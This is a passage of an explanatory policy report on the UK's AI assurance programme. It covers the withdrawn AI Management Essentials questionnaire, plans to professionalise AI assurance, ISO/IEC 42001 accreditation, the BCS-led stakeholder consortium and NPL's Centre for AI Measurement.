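- a roadmap to trusted third-party assurance, due by the end of 2024;
- joint work with the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI, to develop new assurance techniques and encourage their use;
- a Terminology Tool to show how terms in British guidance correspond to those used abroad, beginning with the United States.

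DSIT published the roadmap in September 2025, about eight months late, and used it to announce an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques. It is less clear what happened to the platform. Electronic Specifier's *UK Government unveils new AI assurance platform* described it in November 2024 as "newly launched", but DSIT wrote in its own report only that it was "seeking to develop" the platform, and Tech Monitor noted that it did not yet have a name. DSIT did not mention the platform in the 2025 roadmap or in its 2026 decision on the first tool that the platform was meant to host. Businesses already had a simpler version in the Responsible AI Toolkit, which Slaughter and May's *This is not a drill* describes as an online collection of guidance and research that DSIT had published in March 2024.

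The Terminology Tool is also missing from the roadmap. Business leaders had broadly supported the idea, and half of them wanted it to include definitions, but some feared that firms would assume any technique named in it was compulsory. DSIT had begun work on the tool with the National Physical Laboratory and NIST, the US standards institute. NIST has its own glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, but it doesn't match American terms with British ones.

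Three of the four actions relied mainly on better information or supply. Neither solves the problem that firms pay for assurance while others receive much of the benefit. Solving it requires an incentive, and the closest DSIT's programme came to one was its plan for the platform's first tool, AI Management Essentials (AIME).

### What AIME asked

DSIT's draft *AI Management Essentials* (AIME, 2024) was a questionnaire meant to help businesses assess how well they managed their AI. DSIT intended it mainly for small firms and start-ups, which rarely have time to study long standards. Officials turned themes common to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act into questions, then tested a prototype in three pilots with industry and three workshops. Completing AIME would not prove compliance with any of these sources or earn a business a certificate.

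The draft had 54 questions, counting sub-questions, in ten sections. Three sections covered internal processes (a record of the firm's AI systems, an AI policy, and fairness). Five covered risks (impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias, and data protection). The last two covered how people could report problems and what the firm told outsiders about its systems. Nearly all the questions were multiple choice, with answers such as "yes" or "no", or "for all", "for some" and "not for any".

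In the fairness section, an employer with a tool for sorting job applications would first confirm that it used AI that directly affects individuals. It would then say whether it had a clear definition of fairness for such systems. If not, it would skip to the next section. Otherwise, it would say whether it could detect unfair results, whether it monitored fairness over time, and how often it reviewed its procedures. Like certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the questions covered the employer's procedures, not the tool's results.

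Some questions were demanding for a small business. One asked whether a firm that buys AI from others has records of the "full extent" of the data used to train it. A firm renting a large commercial model could rarely answer yes, because developers seldom disclose that much. Another asked whether the firm responded to concerns in a timely manner, and suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb, taken from the legal deadline for reporting a data breach.

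DSIT intended to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended improvements, but it left both out of the consultation. In the market study, it said it was looking to embed AIME in government procurement "in the medium term", and in the consultation it described how this might work: to win public contracts, companies selling AI to the government would have to complete the questionnaire, which was otherwise voluntary, and show that they met a basic standard.

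### The consultation and the withdrawal

The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and received 65 responses. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool* lists businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services among the respondents. DSIT doesn't give the number from each group and describes opinions in phrases such as "the vast majority" and "some", so readers can't tell how many small firms took part or what they thought as a group.

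DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the government's response, reports that the vast majority of respondents considered AIME valuable and its structure sensible. Overwhelming majorities also liked the plan to turn the tool into an interactive decision tree and agreed that using it in procurement would give firms a strong incentive to manage AI well.

Respondents' main criticism was that AIME had the same questions for everyone. A five-person company that uses a bought-in chatbot has little in common with a developer that trains its own models, and respondents wanted separate routes based on a firm's size and role. Some also found the language too technical, although many thought the tool was pitched at the right level. Respondents disagreed on whether the tool was too demanding for small firms, but most accepted that a procurement requirement could disadvantage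 them against larger competitors. They suggested lighter requirements for small suppliers or small contracts, and a gradual introduction.

Respondents also pointed out that nobody would check the answers. That matters little when a firm uses a questionnaire privately to find its own weaknesses, because it gains nothing from false answers. But if contracts had depended on the results, the government would have had to trust its suppliers or pay for audits. Audits would have brought back much of the cost that self-assessment was meant to avoid, though they would also have created some of the demand for independent assurance that DSIT wanted.

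Other requests conflicted. Respondents asked for simpler language and fewer burdens, but also for new questions on staff skills, ethics and monitoring after a system goes live. Some thought the data protection questions were unnecessary because the law already covered this, while others wanted more of them. DSIT rejected calls to link the tool to particular laws and standards, saying there were too many and they changed too quickly.

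DSIT published its response on 6 February 2026, just over a year after the consultation closed. It said it would not publish AIME, and so would not require it in procurement. It accepted that the tool's scope was too broad, and said that a single approach for every size and type of organisation had not met their different needs well. It also pointed to existing help for businesses, such as the BridgeAI programme's framework for adopting AI.

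These are good reasons to change AIME, but they don't fully explain why DSIT abandoned it. DSIT reports that respondents mostly wanted improvements, and that several noted the planned decision tree could have provided the separate routes. The recommendations respondents asked for were already part of the plan. DSIT doesn't say why it chose to start again rather than revise its draft. The objections to the procurement plan were more serious, though respondents had offered remedies for those too.

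### What is to replace it

DSIT plans guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI, limited to the basics of good management. It may add templates, case studies and online tools. This is narrower than AIME, which also covered developers and large companies. The commitment is also cautious, since DSIT says that the feedback will inform "any work we undertake" and gives no title or date. AIME's consultation page, which DSIT last updated on the day of the response, does not mention a successor.

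In December 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced a self-assessment tool and a new Data and AI Ethics Framework for use across government. A department could use the tool to examine its own work, whereas AIME's questions would have been answered by the companies selling to that department.

The government has since emphasised security in procurement. In May 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether DSIT had assessed requiring independent security checks and red teaming when public bodies buy AI. The minister Ian Murray pointed to EN 304 223, a European standard the UK had helped to write, which sets baseline security requirements for AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A public body buying a recruitment tool could ask for evidence that the supplier meets that standard, but it would need another way to find out whether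 the supplier had checked for bias.

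## Can the UK turn AI assurance into a trusted profession?

An employer who wants an outside firm to check a recruitment tool first has to judge whether the firm is any good. DSIT acknowledged in its September 2025 roadmap that the quality of what assurance firms sell is "currently unclear", and proposed making AI assurance a recognised profession.

Quality is one of four problems described in the roadmap. Firms also struggle to hire people with the right mix of skills, and clients often withhold information that assessors need. The fourth problem is a lack of innovation, because assurance firms see little of how developers build new systems and have little market incentive to invest in new ways of testing them.

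As evidence on quality, DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure counts tools with doubtful metrics, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Governance tools are also a different category from the services that British assurance firms sell, so the figure is weak evidence about the quality of those services.

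DSIT considered three routes to better quality:

- certify or register people, by testing an assessor's knowledge or judging their skills and conduct against a professional standard;
- certify methods, by giving a quality mark to the procedure a firm uses for a bias audit, for example;
- accredit firms, by having UKAS confirm that they are competent and impartial.

None of these would certify the recruitment tool itself, which DSIT left out of the plan. The public may not notice the difference. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market.

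### Why DSIT put people first

DSIT favours starting with people largely because the other two routes have weaknesses. Certifying methods can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost, according to a 2021 survey DSIT cites. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method covers only part of a job. Certification would lock in a method while good practice is still changing, and people might take it as a sign that experts agree when they don't.

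Certifying methods and accrediting firms both depend on standards, and few are available. DSIT gives the example of BSI's algorithm auditing service, which uses ISO/IEC TR 24027 to measure bias consistently, and suggests that certification against this document could follow. But TR 24027 sets no requirements, so someone would have to write them before certification was possible.

The head of tech policy at ICAEW, the accountancy body, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assessors can apply ISAE 3000, an existing international assurance standard, to AI, though she accepts that people may debate whether it is enough. ISAE 3000 covers how to plan the work and report a conclusion, but not how large a gap in pass rates is acceptable.

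DSIT's model for the profession is the UK Cyber Security Council, which was set up partly because cyber security had no universal professional standards. The council wrote a general standard of competence and commitment, then defined specialisms, so that employers can see whether someone is a competent professional and in which areas.

DSIT's objections to certifying methods also apply to certifying people, which weakens its reasoning. An examiner can't test whether a candidate can carry out a bias audit without first deciding what a good bias audit is. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025, and found no coherent set of activities that all of them would call AI assurance. DSIT partly accepts this point, saying that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately may be premature.

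The argument for starting with people is stronger on conduct. A code of ethics can require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and be honest about the limits of their evidence, whichever technical standards they use. A registered person can also learn a new method fairly quickly, while a firm with a certified method may need new approval to change it.

But registering assessors won't show that their methods work, and even an honest, well-qualified assessor may be using an unproven one. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and tells auditors to compare groups' selection rates. One interviewee in *Going pro?* objected that this ignores accuracy. An auditor could do the calculation correctly and report no problem with a tool that picks unsuitable people from every group at the same rate. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger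 measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the institute still saw only limited evidence that current approaches to assurance are effective.

### What an assessor needs to know

DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute examined the skills of AI auditors as an example of what the wider profession might need. They found that every auditor needs to understand regulation, ethics, the sector in which a system operates, and risks and how to reduce them. Auditors must also be able to judge both a system's technical compliance and its effects on society. People who audit an organisation's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

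Relevant courses exist in fields such as cyber security, data science and internal audit, but the research found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. Firms train people themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* described her learning as "all self-driven, self-paced", and said there was no university course for the work.

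The practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues named three essential areas of expertise: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. They thought it unlikely that one person would be expert in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. This is a problem for a plan that begins with individuals, because an employer could hire a firm whose staff are all registered and still find that nobody on the team understands employment law. Accrediting the firm would be a better way to check that its teams have the right mix of expertise.

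Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, much like the Cyber Security Council's. They also report that experienced assessors, who already have clients, may see no reason to sit an exam, in which case a certificate could suggest that its holder is new to the work.

### Accreditation has moved faster

In 2025 DSIT thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from accreditation. Since then, accreditation has advanced further than the profession, at least for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to completing its pilot and 12 more were working through it. UKAS assessors were observing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

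BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first body to gain accreditation, earlier than the January 2026 date BMTA gave. ISOQAR followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also been accredited. The pilot was over by December 2026. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* states that applications remain open and its ordinary operations team now handles them. UKAS also uses a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that audit the management of AI.

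Individuals can now earn accredited certificates too. When DSIT wrote the roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended its accreditation of PECB, a certification company, to two of PECB's schemes, one for people who lead the introduction of ISO/IEC 42001 in an organisation and one for people who lead audits against it (PECB, 2026). PECB's description of them as people "implementing and auditing AI systems" is too broad, because the certificates cover only the management of AI.

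The practitioners in *Going pro?* were sceptical about ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. They complained that assessors often check only whether a process exists, not how good it is. One auditor said a firm could meet some of the criteria with very little work or an enormous amount. ISO/IEC 42006 should make auditors more competent, but it doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 more demanding.

### What an assessor has to see

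Even competent assessors need information about the system they are assessing. DSIT says this may include the system's purpose and limits, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, records of monitoring and updates, and documents on how the organisation manages it. Some services need only the documents, while others need full "white box" access to the system's inner workings.

The questions an auditor can answer about the employer's recruitment tool depend on their level of access. With documents alone, they can find out whether the supplier has a procedure for detecting bias. With a record of applicants and decisions, they can calculate pass rates for different groups. If they can run the tool themselves, they can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the address and see whether the result changes. If it does, they would probably need to look inside the model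 to work out how the address affects the result.

Some clients refuse to share information with auditors because their training data is commercially valuable. Others put delivery first or don't recognise the risks of their own systems, and some keep such poor records that they couldn't provide the information if they wanted to. Caution is sometimes justified, because giving auditors more than they need puts security and privacy at risk for no benefit.

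DSIT suggests three remedies. The first is secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an assessor can run tests without the developer giving up control of the model. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried them out. The second is standards for transparency, such as IEEE 7001. This standard is voluntary and binding only if a law or contract refers to it, although DSIT writes that it "requires" transparency from all government-funded AI systems. The third is guidelines on what a client should expect to share. DSIT assigned the groundwork for these to its consortium, and said only that it would "explore levers" to put them into practice later.

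The government has the same problem with access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the AI Security Institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and so relies on their goodwill. A private assessor can at least write access into the contract, although a client who dislikes the terms can hire another assessor.

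### The consortium

On 8 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it, with the technologist Emma McGuigan as chair and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as vice-chair. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall. Industry has a separate advisory group, led by techUK.

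BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what assurance professionals need to know and be able to do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code, and a process for registering people |
| Information access | Requirements for access to information |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt, and on making UK professional standards work abroad |
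| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth, on getting the consortium's work adopted and on future professionalisation |

The registration process is more ambitious than the roadmap, which left registration until the code and the skills framework were in place. DSIT had cited BCS's call for a register as evidence of growing demand, and BCS now leads the work on it. BCS has relevant experience, but it may also gain members and fees if assessors feel they need to register. Groves and colleagues had also found that many of their interviewees thought their own organisation should do the certifying, and warned that without a trusted body, people with other interests could capture the field. Having UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute as members may help prevent this. Lara Groves, the institute researcher who led the study, welcomed the launch.

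The institute is the only founding member whose main concern is the effect of AI on the public. No trade union or consumer group is on the list, although *Going pro?* had urged standards bodies to work with unions and civil society. A job applicant and a software supplier would have different views of what an honest audit should disclose.

techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a review meeting in London on 28 September, described the consortium's code, skills framework and map of information access as under way. Participants were due to test the "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience, so some draft probably existed. The programme still listed the lack of an agreed framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems. The consortium's first year runs until June 2027, so its deliverables are not yet late.

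### A voluntary code and a paying client

DSIT counts an assurance firm as a third party if it is independent of the organisations that build or use the system. Groves and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the organisation it assesses. By that definition, most of the firms the roadmap is meant to help would probably be second-party. The client chooses and pays the firm, and can hire a different one next time. Groves and colleagues note that in other fields an institution such as a government may appoint the assessor, but the roadmap doesn't propose this.

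BCS says the code of ethics will cover independence. Its effect will depend on what happens to people who break it, and *Going pro?* concludes that any certification scheme needs a way to deal with malpractice. Two interviewees wanted regulators to do this. Under a voluntary scheme, the worst penalty would presumably be removal from the register, and the person could still work in AI assurance because no UK law reserves it for registered people.

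The interviewees also doubted that demand would grow without legal pressure. Two saw too little incentive to use assurance without AI-specific regulation and liability rules, and one proposed compulsory annual audits from 2027. But another interviewee complained that the EU's Digital Services Act had made audits of online platforms so demanding that the work went mostly to the four largest accountancy firms. A similar British law could leave little work for the small specialists that DSIT wants to support.

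Industry replies that demand is growing anyway. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) argues that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and some buyers write AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures for how common these practices are, and its members include firms that sell assurance. *Going pro?* gives one good example, in which a multinational consulting firm asked a supplier to get certified. The supplier found the process intensive but could then sell to the consulting firm's competitors as well. If one certificate can satisfy several customers, a supplier may well pay for it even if no law requires it.

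Groves and colleagues offer car safety as a model of how markets can lead. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and published evidence that the belt worked, and other manufacturers followed. The rest of the history is less encouraging for a voluntary policy, because the UK also relied on legal duties. It required manufacturers to fit seat belts from 1965 but didn't require drivers to wear them until 1983, 24 years after Volvo introduced its belt.

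### From an innovation fund to a measurement centre

Better research could reduce the risk that qualified people will use unproven methods. The roadmap announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge gave four teams just over £500,000 in total.

Most of the new money appears to have gone to NPL. On 7 January 2026 DSIT decided to give NPL a contract worth £10.5 million, or £12.6 million with VAT, to set up the Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records that the contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and was a direct award, so other organisations could not compete for it. Crick describes the Centre as part of the Innovation Fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund's £11 million, at most £500,000 remains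 for anyone else, and with VAT the contract exceeds the fund.

It's unclear whether outside firms can still apply for funding. In September 2026, several months after the promised spring round, techUK referred to the fund "as it opens for applications". NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the invitation to an event on 10 November, mentions "future funding and support opportunities". NPL may therefore pass on some of its money, and its contract includes helping industry to develop and check new assurance products. Neither organisation gave a date or a budget for a competition.

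There is a reasonable case for choosing NPL. Assurance firms need common ways to measure performance and uncertainty, and a national laboratory with four years of funding is better placed to develop them than a handful of start-ups with small grants. But the small firms in the roadmap lost a chance to develop their own ideas. The funding is also modest. The Centre will receive about £2.6 million a year, whereas on the day DSIT launched the consortium, the government announced £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports.

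Until 9 October, the Centre was asking assurance firms, developers, buyers and regulators what they couldn't test and where public support would help. It planned to use the answers to help decide which problems to tackle first.

### Which department is in charge

DSIT is being broken up, and the Prime Minister redistributed its functions on 22 July 2026. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), with a wider role in supporting new industries. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) doesn't name the department that takes over AI assurance.

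BIST is the department most likely to be responsible for AI assurance policy. Catherine Page, a BIST deputy director responsible for AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the AI sector, was due to speak for the government at NPL's launch event. BIST also holds the agreement under which the government appoints UKAS, according to PECB. If BIST is responsible for assurance policy too, one department now oversees both accreditation and the plan for a profession, which DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade used to divide.

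The change also separates teams that had been together in DSIT. The AI Security Institute, which techUK expected to work with NPL on measurement, now answers to the Cabinet Office, as do the officials who promote AI in public services. BIST would probably need those officials' support to revive the idea behind AIME, that government suppliers should have to show they manage AI well.
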